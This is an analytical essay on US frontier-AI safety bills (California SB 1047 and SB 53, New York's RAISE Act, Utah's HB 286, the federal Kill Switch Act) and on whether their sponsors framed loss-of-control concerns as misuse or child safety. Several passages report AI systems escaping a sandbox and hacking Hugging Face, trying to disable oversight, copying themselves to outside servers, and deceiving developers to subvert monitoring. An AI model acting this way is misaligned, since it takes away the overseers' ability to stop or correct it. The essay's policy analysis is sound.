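# The legitimacy of passing catastrophic AI risk laws on misuse grounds

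## Misuse, loss of control and the laws that cover both

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Utah and the US Congress have taken up bills that require the makers of the most capable AI models to guard against mass harm. Supporters often cite dangers that people already recognise, such as chatbots that hurt children or criminals who use AI to build weapons. Some of the most active supporters worry more that AI systems will escape human control. Critics say that emphasising the familiar dangers hides the real reason for the law from the voters and legislators who decide on it. Defenders reply that people can support a sound safety rule for different reasons and need not agree on which one matters.

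A hearing in Utah shows how one vote can cover different dangers. On January 27, 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, told a committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide with the guidance of ChatGPT, as Cabrera reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). The committee voted unanimously to recommend Fiefia's bill, HB 286. The bill required plans to protect children, but its text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), also covered AI models that cause mass death by "evading control", a very different danger from the one in Raine's case. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that publicly applauded the bill, described its aim in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* as reducing "risks of severe harm from advanced AI", which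 doesn't specify which harm its staff fear most.

The evidence on California's earlier bill, SB 1047, is a little clearer. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the bill's drafters targeted the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. One prominent supporter was Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had funding from Open Philanthropy, which has well-known ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risk that AI destroys humanity. But funding is only indirect evidence of motive, and Hendrycks said the bill was about national security.

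### Five bills, 2024 to 2026

The American dispute has mainly concerned five bills. All of them apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which legislators have mostly defined by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

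- California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required safety protocols, testing, audits and a shutdown capability; both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- California's SB 53 (2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.
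- New York's RAISE Act (2025) passed in June and got the governor's signature in December; after amendments in March 2026 it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- Utah's HB 286 (2026) combined duties like those of SB 53 with child protection plans; the state House set it aside days after the White House came out against it, as the broadcaster UPR reported in *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).
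- The federal AI Kill Switch Act (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to slow down or stop; in late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Four kinds of risk

Present harm is damage that people already attribute to AI, such as Adam Raine's death, deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. People agree that such cases exist but disagree about their cause and extent, such as how much a chatbot contributed to a particular death or how common the problem is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) counts teenage suicides as the first social harms of language models, but treats the claim that AI is harmful for children as far too broad.

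Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for instance an attacker who gets a model's help in making and releasing a pathogen. In 2024 critics of SB 1047 attacked this part of the bill as speculative, though misuse can sound like a more practical concern than loss of control. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The demonstrable risks she listed included misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Anthropic, a developer the bill would have covered, said its work with biodefence and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years.

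The period covered by that forecast isn't over, and the evidence so far is mixed. The evidence on cyberattacks has moved closer to Anthropic's view. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that the Commerce Department resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, though this is evidence of an ability to attack rather than of an actual attack. Claims about biological weapons are still about the future. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says only that frontier systems could "soon" give meaningful help. Waiting for proof is also risky. A staff analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that early measures might turn out to be useless, but that delay might leave society unprepared or make it too late to act.

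Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot stop. The nearest thing to a real example came in July 2026. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment where the company was testing it, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Lieu's office took the episode as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical.

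It is an imperfect example, however, because OpenAI said that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The company had therefore asked for attacks, though not on a real business. The breach also does not show that people could not have stopped the system. It is now hard to deny that AI agents sometimes break out of the limits their developers set. There is still much dispute over whether a future system could do so in a way that people could not correct, and kill large numbers of people.

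The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines loss of control more loosely. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" exists as soon as a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone could stop it. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The term covers any cause, so in principle an engineered pandemic could qualify as well as an uncontrollable AI. When supporters of AI laws raise existential risk, they usually mean the risk from uncontrollable AI. In Lieu's announcement, for example, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, one of the groups behind the Kill Switch Act, referred to "the risk of human extinction posed by superintelligent AI", meaning AI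 far more capable than people. This is the most disputed reason for AI laws, since it concerns systems that do not yet exist and no past case could settle the matter.

The laws themselves set a much lower bar than extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

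- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers misuse, and the evasion clause covers loss of control. The clause on unsupervised crime could cover either, because it applies whether or not a person set the model going. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd could still vote for a catastrophic risk provision with a threshold of 50 casualties.

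### Requirements that work against both

Many of the requirements in these bills are risk-neutral mechanisms, meaning that they work against both misuse and loss of control, whichever danger a legislator has in mind. The same few mechanisms appear in many of the bills.

SB 53 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write a safety plan explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, post it online and follow it. The version of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before public release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 is less strict about testing, requiring large developers to publish summaries of whatever assessments their own plans call for.

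Officials learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection helps when a company would rather keep quiet, because it shields employees from retaliation for warning their employer or a regulator about a catastrophic risk.

Shutdown powers go further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to halt training and switch off every copy of a model under their control. The Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. The bill would also help somewhat against misuse, because companies would have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use that risks breaking the law.

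The overlap is easiest to see in the remaining mechanism, the protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a full copy and enough hardware can run the model. If a criminal group steals the weights of a frontier model, it can retrain its copy to remove the safeguards and then ask for help with a weapon. The developer cannot cut the group off, because the copy runs on the group's own machines. If the model instead copies its own weights to an outside server while working inside the company, the developer again cannot correct the copy or switch it off. Strict limits on which people and programs can read the weights, and an alarm on large outgoing transfers, would help in both cases.

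SB 1047 treated misuse and loss of control as one problem. A single line in its definition of a safety incident lists both "theft" and "escape of the model weights". There is some evidence for the risk of escape. Chaudhry says that in controlled testing, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

Safeguards against misuse and loss of control do not overlap perfectly. A company that worried only about thieves might guard the edge of its network and pay less attention to what the model can reach from the inside. Some clauses are also hardly neutral between the two risks. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, a requirement that makes most sense to someone who takes loss of control seriously.

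Present harm is a weaker justification for these laws. Securing a model's weights doesn't protect a teenager who is talking to the official version of a chatbot. TechNet, a network of technology executives, made a related complaint about HB 286, that it "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. TechNet had an obvious interest in the bill's failure, but the distinction it drew is real.

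### Why advocates lead with misuse

Someone who wants these mechanisms mainly because of loss of control still has good reasons to talk about misuse first. Misuse is familiar, with a culprit such as a terrorist or a hacker and with victims, so explaining it requires no theory of how a machine might come to pursue its own goals. Harm to children is even more persuasive. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that very few incidents provoke public outcry as readily, and adds that some people with a broader quarrel with AI see child safety as a "useful entry point". It names nobody, so its remark describes incentives and is not evidence against any particular group. Many people worry about both misuse and loss of control, and they are not hiding anything when they start with the one that is easier to explain.

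Misuse also gives drafters existing law to build on, because legislators have long dealt with weapons and computer crime. Even where the California bills deal with a model acting largely on its own, they borrow from the law on human wrongdoing. SB 1047 would have covered mass-casualty conduct by a lightly supervised model if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. No comparable body of law exists for AI systems that escape their developers' control, which is partly why the Kill Switch Act needed its own definition of loss of control.

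Framing a bill around misuse also attracts allies. Officials who deal with weapons and critical infrastructure have authority, both parties readily listen to them, and a bill about bioweapons or cyberattacks falls within their work. Hendrycks described SB 1047 in those terms, and the Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. But the framing also gave OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, grounds to argue that a bill about national security risks belonged in Congress and not in a state legislature.

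The incidents of 2026 have weakened the reasons for continuing to justify these laws on misuse grounds. Lieu says openly that powerful AI systems can "go rogue", and Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, talks of ensuring that humans can still control the technology they build. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, with Moran as one of its chairs. Its members plan to call on contacts in the intelligence community whether someone compromises an AI system or a system malfunctions by itself.

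## When a bill's public case differs from its contents or its sponsors' motives

Ted Lieu says openly that he wants a shutdown power because AI systems can go rogue, so it would be hard to accuse him of hiding his reason. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 is a harder case. Fiefia argued for it in the Utah House with the story of a teenager's suicide, but the bill would also have required AI companies to report quarterly to the state on the dangers of models used only by their own staff. Whether he misled anyone depends on what one compares his speeches with.

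### Text, purpose, public case and motive

People who complain that a bill hides its real purpose often fail to distinguish between its text, its statutory purpose, the public case for it and the motives of the people behind it.

Legislators vote on a bill's text, and companies must obey that text once it becomes law. The text is public, and people who disagree about what it covers can usually settle the question by reading it.

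The statutory purpose is the aim that a reader can find in the text. Some drafters state it explicitly. An Illinois bill on frontier models includes a declared intent to create more transparency and a list of findings that mentions "significant catastrophic risk." HB 286 has no findings or purpose clause, so a reader has to infer its aim from the duties it would have imposed.

A bill's public case is the set of reasons people give for it in speeches, press releases, hearings and advertisements. These reasons vary with the speaker and the audience, so one bill can have several public cases.

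A motive is the actual reason a particular sponsor, funder or legislator acts. Motives are the hardest of the four to establish because the best evidence, such as private messages or what someone refuses to give up in negotiation, rarely becomes public. Cabrera reported that Fiefia told the committee he had already dropped a mandatory outside audit. But that concession reveals little about his motives, since an audit could have served both the child safety and catastrophic risk halves of the bill.

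Anyone can check the public case for a bill against its text, but a gap between the public case and a sponsor's motive usually has to be inferred. The public case can also match one and not the other. Suppose a legislator who cares only about children sponsors a bill that specialists helped write. He may describe his motive honestly but leave out half of what the bill does. A colleague may explain every clause but never mention why she backs the bill.

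### Whose motive?

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that a legislature is a group of people with many motives, so talk of "the" intent behind a law has no clear meaning.

Suppose that three legislators vote on a bill with a clause on chatbots, a clause on bioweapons and a clause on models that escape control. Each of them cares a great deal about one clause and mildly dislikes the other two. The bill passes 3–0, although no single reason for it has the support of more than one member. If the chair had put the clauses to separate votes, all three would have failed. (Some states limit this kind of bundling with rules that confine a bill to one subject.)

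The Utah committee may have been a little like this. The Utah House of Representatives' official report (2026) gives the vote as 8–0, with two other members not counted on either side. Some of the eight had doubts. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* reports that Paul Cutler wanted clearer definitions and that Leah Hansen said families also had a responsibility to keep their children safe. Neither remark shows why they voted yes, and the other six may have had reasons of their own.

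Shepsle's argument doesn't refute the charge against Fiefia, who is one person and either withheld a reason or didn't. But it does mean that critics have to name whose motive they are talking about, rather than say that "the real motive" of HB 286 was loss of control. For the same reason, Fiefia's supporters can't defend the bill by saying that the committee's real motive was child safety.

### Emphasis, omission, denial and disguise

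Sponsors can be more or less candid about their bills. A hypothetical state senator, Ruth Hale, fears most that AI systems will escape human control. She sponsors a bill that would require developers to watch for large transfers of model weights out of their networks. This monitoring would help guard against both thieves and a model that copies itself.

- Emphasis: Hale states the disputed reason but doesn't stress it. She talks for nine minutes about foreign hackers and for one minute about models that copy themselves.
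- Omission: Hale leaves the disputed reason out. Her whole speech is about hackers, although the bill has a plainly worded clause on self-copying.
- Denial: Hale disowns the reason when someone asks. A reporter wants to know whether she is worried about AI escaping control, and she replies that she doesn't legislate science fiction.
- Disguise: The text itself hides what the clause does. Its heading is "Theft of trade secrets", and only a cross-reference in a distant schedule extends "theft" to transfers that no human started.

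The degrees differ in how hard it is to find out the truth. If a speech has the wrong emphasis, a listener only has to hear all of it. After an omission, they have to read the bill, and after a denial, they also have to disbelieve its sponsor. Disguise is worse for legislators in particular, because even a member who reads the bill before voting may miss its purpose.

Omission is the hardest to judge, since every speech leaves something out. An omission matters more if the missing reason would have changed votes, and less if an opponent supplies it at the same hearing. If a sponsor mentions loss of control to a newspaper but not in committee, the sponsor has omitted it for the committee but has only given it less emphasis for the newspaper's readers.

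### Children for catastrophe, misuse for loss of control

It also matters which familiar danger a bill's supporters cite in place of the disputed one. Two such substitutions are common in debates about AI laws, and they affect listeners differently.

One approach is to argue for a bill on misuse grounds when its sponsor is really worried about loss of control. A legislator who votes for Hale's bill because of hackers may be annoyed to learn of Hale's real concern, but she still gets the protection she wanted, because the clause applies whichever risk is involved.

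The other is to cite present harm in place of catastrophic risk. This requires more trust from the listener. A legislator who accepts that chatbots can harm teenagers has not thereby accepted any claim about incidents that kill more than 50 people. If the bill contains only catastrophic risk provisions, she gets nothing she voted for. If it also has a separate clause on children, she gets that clause and much else she may never have considered.

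HB 286 had such a clause, which is why it is a hard case.

### What HB 286 would have required

The bill contained real protections for children. The text that the committee adopted, published by the Utah Legislature, covered chatbots that were run by a large frontier developer, had at least a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors. ChatGPT, the chatbot in Adam Raine's case, easily fits this description. The developer would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan that dealt with the risk of a chatbot causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Before putting a new model into the chatbot, the developer would also have had to publish a summary of its child safety assessments.

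The catastrophic risk provisions were at least as extensive. They used the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53 and set out ten things that a company's plan for such risks must cover, against seven for the child protection plan. Several clauses dealt directly with loss of control:

- The definition of catastrophic risk included a model "evading control of the frontier developer or user".
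- Companies would have had to report a loss of control that injured even one person.
- As under SB 53, they would also have had to report certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.
- Large developers would have had to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

The quarterly summaries are the clearest sign that the bill was about more than its public case. Protecting children doesn't explain them, since children don't talk to a model that a company keeps to itself. Misuse provides some reason for them, since an employee might abuse an internal model or a thief might steal it. But they make most sense as a response to worries about what the model itself might do. The bill also required large developers to plan for the risk that a model used internally would circumvent oversight, which suggests the same concern.

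The text's history also suggests that catastrophic risk was the core and child safety the addition. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a sympathetic analysis, found that HB 286 largely mirrored SB 53 and went further mainly on child safety. But the version Fiefia introduced in January, also on the Utah Legislature's website, already paired the two plans, so the child protection plan was not added at the last minute to rescue a failing bill.

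The bill does not disguise its contents. The words "evading control" appear in the definitions on the third of thirteen pages, and the clause on deception is just as explicit. A hurried member could have missed them, because the official summary at the top of the bill refers to "public safety and child protection plans" and never uses the word "catastrophic". "Public safety plan" is also a mild name for a plan to prevent mass death. But the bill defines the term, and anyone who read the definitions would have known what it meant.

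### The sponsors' press release and their poll

The press release that Utah Policy published has the same two halves as the bill. It mentions "the most severe risks" from advanced AI, and risks to children and to public safety. Readers could tell that the bill covered something besides children, but not what, because the release doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade control. The release therefore omits loss of control. Its treatment of catastrophic risk in general is a matter of emphasis rather than omission, but only barely, because "severe" could equally describe the suicide of one child.

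The poll figure in the release is less informative than it looks. The headline says 90% of Utah voters support the bill, but further down, in something closer to the poll's wording, the release says 90% support requiring AI developers to adopt safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". That question combines two aims. Someone who cared only about children would have said yes, as would someone who cared only about bioweapons, and neither would have learned from the phrase "critical risks" that the bill dealt with AI systems evading control.

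The Deseret News (2026) reported that the pollster, Public Opinion Strategies, was working for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, the two advocacy groups quoted in the release. It also reported that more than 90% of voters supported every component of the bill. That makes it less likely that concern for children alone explains the result, but high support for publishing plans and reporting incidents would still not show which dangers voters had in mind.

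A separate survey, the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), gives better evidence on misuse. It covered 6,200 voters nationwide, more than 500 of them in Utah, and included questions about fining AI companies in several scenarios. According to the Deseret News, more than 70% of Utah voters favoured major penalties if a company's AI gave terrorists bomb-making instructions, and a similar share did if it persuaded a teenager to commit suicide or interfered with the power grid. The institute supported HB 286 and wrote openly of "catastrophic harms". The results suggest that the sponsors could have talked about misuse without losing public support, but they don't show how voters would have reacted to a speech about AI systems that evade human control.

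### What Fiefia told legislators

Fiefia began his presentation to the committee with a long account of Adam's death, which Ginos (2026) reports most fully in *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety*. Fiefia described how Adam first used the chatbot for homework help and came to confide in it, quoted several of its replies, and ended with Adam's mother finding her son. He blamed the company for rushing out a new version to keep up with a competitor. His fellow witness, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said that children suffer most from AI.

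The story was relevant to the bill. Fiefia complained that a company had put speed ahead of safety, and requiring companies to publish a safety plan and follow it is a reasonable response. UPR reported that he repeated the point on the House floor on February 5, saying the company hadn't followed its own safety protocols. But the story supports only the child protection plan and the general idea of holding companies to their word, not quarterly reports on models that the public cannot use.

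Besides HB 286, Fiefia was sponsoring HB 438, which would have prohibited chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and required them to refer suicidal users to crisis services. He told the Deseret News in January that both bills "come from the same place", namely that AI is already shaping children's lives. This was arguably a better argument for HB 438, which it describes fairly, than for HB 286, because it leaves out at least half of that bill's text.

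In the hearing, Fiefia did ask companies to explain how they would keep "the public safe" as well as children. But no published account of his remarks to the committee or on the floor has him mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A passing reference could have gone unreported, but on the available evidence, he left both catastrophic misuse and loss of control out of what he told legislators. His one decent excuse is that sponsors naturally spend their time on what is new, and he told the committee that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of the bill and one that other states didn't require.

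TechNet complained at the same hearing about mixing child safety with frontier model rules, so anyone listening learned that the bill had a second half. This makes the omission less serious than if only supporters had spoken, although TechNet's complaint was about compliance and did not explain what the second half was for.

Fiefia said more to the press, pointing out to the Deseret News in mid-February that suspected Chinese government operators had used Anthropic's Claude for cyberattacks on 30 organisations. For readers of that article, the public case did include catastrophic misuse, or at least a milder version of it, so the gap shrinks to a difference in emphasis, although loss of control was still missing. The public case for this one bill therefore made both substitutions. A child's death stood in for catastrophic risk, and when Fiefia did turn to larger dangers, he chose an example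 in which humans were to blame.

### Did he deny anything?

Fiefia came closest to denial when he told the committee that the bill "doesn't touch development, which means it doesn't stifle innovation." The bill's text doesn't fully support this. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a company's development of a model as well as from its use, and it would have required companies to review those risks before using a model extensively in-house. Some of the duties would therefore have begun well before a model's public release.

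The remark can be defended. The bill would not have told companies how to train a model or what it may say, and Fiefia was answering the fear that the state would micromanage them. Nobody seems to have asked him whether he was worried about AI escaping control, so he had no occasion to deny it. The remark is better described as an overstatement about the bill's burden than as a denial of its purpose.

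Still, Fiefia overstated a point that mattered. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader and the Legislature's main authority on AI, had objected in January that HB 286 might influence how companies create future models. Until then, Utah had regulated what AI products do to consumers and left the underlying technology alone. A legislator who shared Cullimore's view and believed Fiefia would have thought the problem had gone away.

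### How the case narrowed in the retelling

Others made the bill sound even more like a child safety bill than Fiefia had. TechBuzz News (2026) reported the 90% poll result as support for safety protocols "to protect children" and left out any mention of the critical risks. The Utah PTA, an association of parents and teachers, described the bill to its members almost entirely in terms of how AI products affect children.

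Coverage of HB 286 changed the meaning of "catastrophic risks," which in the bill concerned mass death. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) called the bill a child safety measure but correctly explained that companies would have to review both "catastrophic risks" and harms to children. Mondaq's legal digest *White House AI Policy Update* then cited KUER's interview with Fiefia and described the catastrophic risks that chatbots may pose to children.

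It would be unfair to blame Fiefia for other people's summaries, but they show what omission can lead to even when nobody lies. Each writer repeated the part that was easiest to remember, which was always the part about the children.

At least one supporter made the disputed argument about loss of control in public. In a Deseret News (2026) opinion essay on February 25, an advocate who wanted to revive the bill quoted the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, on the possibility of a superintelligence "beyond our control", and warned that such a system might inflict harm itself or be used to inflict it. But the essay's argument that Utah had every right to prepare was about bad actors using AI. The essay also can't have informed the committee's vote, because it appeared almost three weeks after the House had put the bill aside.

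### What can be said about motives

There is no good evidence that Fiefia's motive differed from the one he gave. He had worked on child safety and technology before, had met parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots, and sponsored a second bill on the same subject. He may have cared mainly about children and regarded the rest of HB 286 as sensible extra protection. If so, his public case differed from the bill's contents but not from his motive.

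His allies may have had other priorities. TechBuzz News reported that the Secure AI Project "helped shape the legislation", and the group's stated aim gives it good reason to want the clauses on loss of control. But it also supported the child protection plan, and helping to shape a bill doesn't prove that it wrote any particular clause.

Some parents who campaigned for HB 286 had motives that didn't fit either half of the bill very well. Jennie DeSerio told the Deseret News (2026) that TikTok's recommendations had driven her son to suicide. She and eight other parents wrote to Utah's leaders asking them to reconsider the bill. Its child protection plan covered only chatbots, so it would not have applied to video feeds like TikTok's. DeSerio wanted AI companies to be open about their risks and saw the bill as a start.

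### How the bill ended

The House never took a final vote on HB 286. On February 5, after Fiefia's floor speech, members "circled" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside temporarily. House leaders had unresolved questions about it, according to the Deseret News. On February 12, the White House sent state leaders its memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its one-sentence message calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

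UPR's account reverses this order, putting the White House memo first, but the bill tracker PRIA's (2026) action record shows that the House had already stopped. Private pressure may still have come earlier. Axios' *Scoop* reported in mid-February that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any change that would make it acceptable.

The White House was no more open about its reasons than Fiefia was about loss of control. The memo contains no argument. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the administration had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when KUER asked.

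On March 2 the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that the bill would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". His remark shows that the people who controlled the House calendar knew the bill covered more than child safety, whatever Fiefia left out of his speeches. It also shows a risk of presenting a broad bill as a child safety bill, since Schultz could then treat the rest of the text as excessive. But he did not say which clauses troubled him, and his complaint may have been about regulating development rather than about loss of control.

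The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and struck its enacting clause on March 6. Better Utah's legislative tracker shows that it was then filed with the bills not passed. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, a Utah child safety advocate, said the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill. That is plausible, but the bill was already in trouble, so it is uncertain how much its failure reveals about backlash.

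The narrower HB 438 got further, passing the House 68–1 before the Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA. Child safety alone evidently appealed to far more House members than were ready to take up HB 286, but it wasn't enough to pass a law.

Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and by late November he was senator-elect, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. If he tries again, he may have to argue for the two halves of his bill separately. A federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from requiring frontier developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would leave state rules that protect minors in place. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has explained it in a way that would let more protective state laws survive. Without that exception,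 Utah could keep something like the child protection plan but would probably lose the provisions on catastrophic risk.

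## The charge as made against particular bills and campaigns

Critics suspected the backers of Utah's HB 286 of using child protection to hide their real reasons for the bill. In 2024, critics had made much the same accusation against the backers of California's SB 1047, with bioterrorism as the alleged cover story. Later bills have mentioned loss of control more openly, so people who distrust their backers have to base their suspicion on something else, such as who funds the campaigns.

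### SB 1047 and the turn to bioterrorism

The most direct accusation came from the newsletter From the New World, whose writer claimed that SB 1047 was really about slowing down AI research and that its backers had responded to opposition by "trying to frame" it as a bill about bioterrorism. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, the same writer blamed the bill on a movement that believed advanced AI could lead to human extinction and was funded by a few very rich donors.

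Most of the evidence concerned the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit. From the New World reprinted a passage by Dean Ball, a policy writer who also opposed SB 1047. Ball wrote that the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had set up a separate lobbying group after inquiries from policymakers, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. He said the Center and Hendrycks then "drafted the bill in all but name".

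The Center did have an important, public role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), lists the Center's lobbying arm as one of the bill's three sponsors. (In California, a "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes a bill or helps write it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its "author".) The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group now known as Encode AI, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

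Ball's claim about the drafting probably gives the Center too much credit. The author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who supported the bill, later wrote about the campaign with help from anonymous insiders. He says that many of the bill's specifics came from all three sponsors. Economic Security came up with the idea of a public computing cluster for researchers, and someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the AI safety groups'.

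The Center had stated its fears publicly. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Assembly analysis quotes the statement in full and names the Center as its publisher, so members who read the analysis learned both who was sponsoring the bill and what the sponsor feared.

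From the New World also cited evidence from the critics' opponents. It quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about uncontrollable AI, as saying that many people at other organisations agreed with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". This is the best evidence that some advocates hold back their main reason. But the quotation names nobody, so it can't show that Wiener or Hendrycks was one of them.

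### What legislators could read in the bill

The findings and definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, never mention extinction or use the phrase "loss of control". Only one of the four findings describes a specific danger, which is that without proper human controls, future AI could "be used to create novel threats", such as biological and nuclear weapons. Someone who read only those sections would have taken SB 1047 for a law about misuse.

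The definitions go further and list four ways in which a safety incident can raise the risk of mass harm. The first is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the second includes the escape of a model's weights. The bill would also have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with the possibility that one model could help modify or create another in a dangerous way. So the bill covered loss of control, though readers had to recognise it from the description.

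The staff analysis was blunter than the bill. It opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff then repeat those words to describe what the bill would help to prevent, and they explain the shutdown requirement as a precaution against "rogue models". The committee's members had the analysis before the hearing, so Wiener and his allies did not disguise the bill.

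The accusation of a pivot to bioterrorism is half right. The June version of Wiener's bill already put weapons first among the harms it covered. It also addressed loss of control, by covering a model that autonomously did what would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Wiener kept this clause when he came under pressure, though by August he had redefined the crimes and changed "autonomously" to "limited human oversight".

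The emphasis shifted, though. In June the committee's staff wrote about extinction, and in August the bill's author wrote about pathogens and power cuts.

### Wiener's reply to Lofgren

In an August 7 letter posted on the House Science Committee Democrats' website (2024), Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that his bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She did not accuse him of hiding anything, and wrote that she was confident of his good intentions but equally confident that the bill would be bad for California.

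Wiener (2024) answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, complaining that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with a taste for science fiction. He wrote that the bill dealt with "very tangible" dangers, such as novel pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He described these harms as catastrophic, "though not necessarily existential", and said that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind, whatever one thought of them, "are not the focus of this legislation".

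Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same case to the public in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*. Gandhi wrote about AI systems that could create bioweapons or crash critical infrastructure, and insisted, "These aren't science fiction scenarios."

Wiener's letter comes closer to a denial than anything Fiefia said in Utah. Lofgren had raised existential risk, and Wiener wrote that it was not the bill's focus. That was a mostly fair description of the text. The bill's thresholds were mass casualties or $500 million in damage, far short of extinction, and the first two harms it listed were weapons and cyberattacks.

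His letter gave a qualified denial about existential risk, but it never mentioned that the bill also dealt with models acting on their own, which was the part that had given Lofgren's complaint some basis. He defended the shutdown requirement by explaining that it applied only to models in the developer's possession, but he didn't say why a developer might need to shut one down.

It is harder to say whether Wiener misrepresented his motive. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The blog's author adds that an acquaintance once explained AI risk to the senator, who apparently took it to heart. So Wiener had very likely heard the argument about loss of control, but he may still have cared more about bioweapons.

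Other supporters disagreed about what the bill was for. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) told readers of The Nation that existential risks were not SB 1047's "direct concern". Astral Codex Ten, many of whose readers had followed the subject for years, described the bill as meant to reduce "the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophes".

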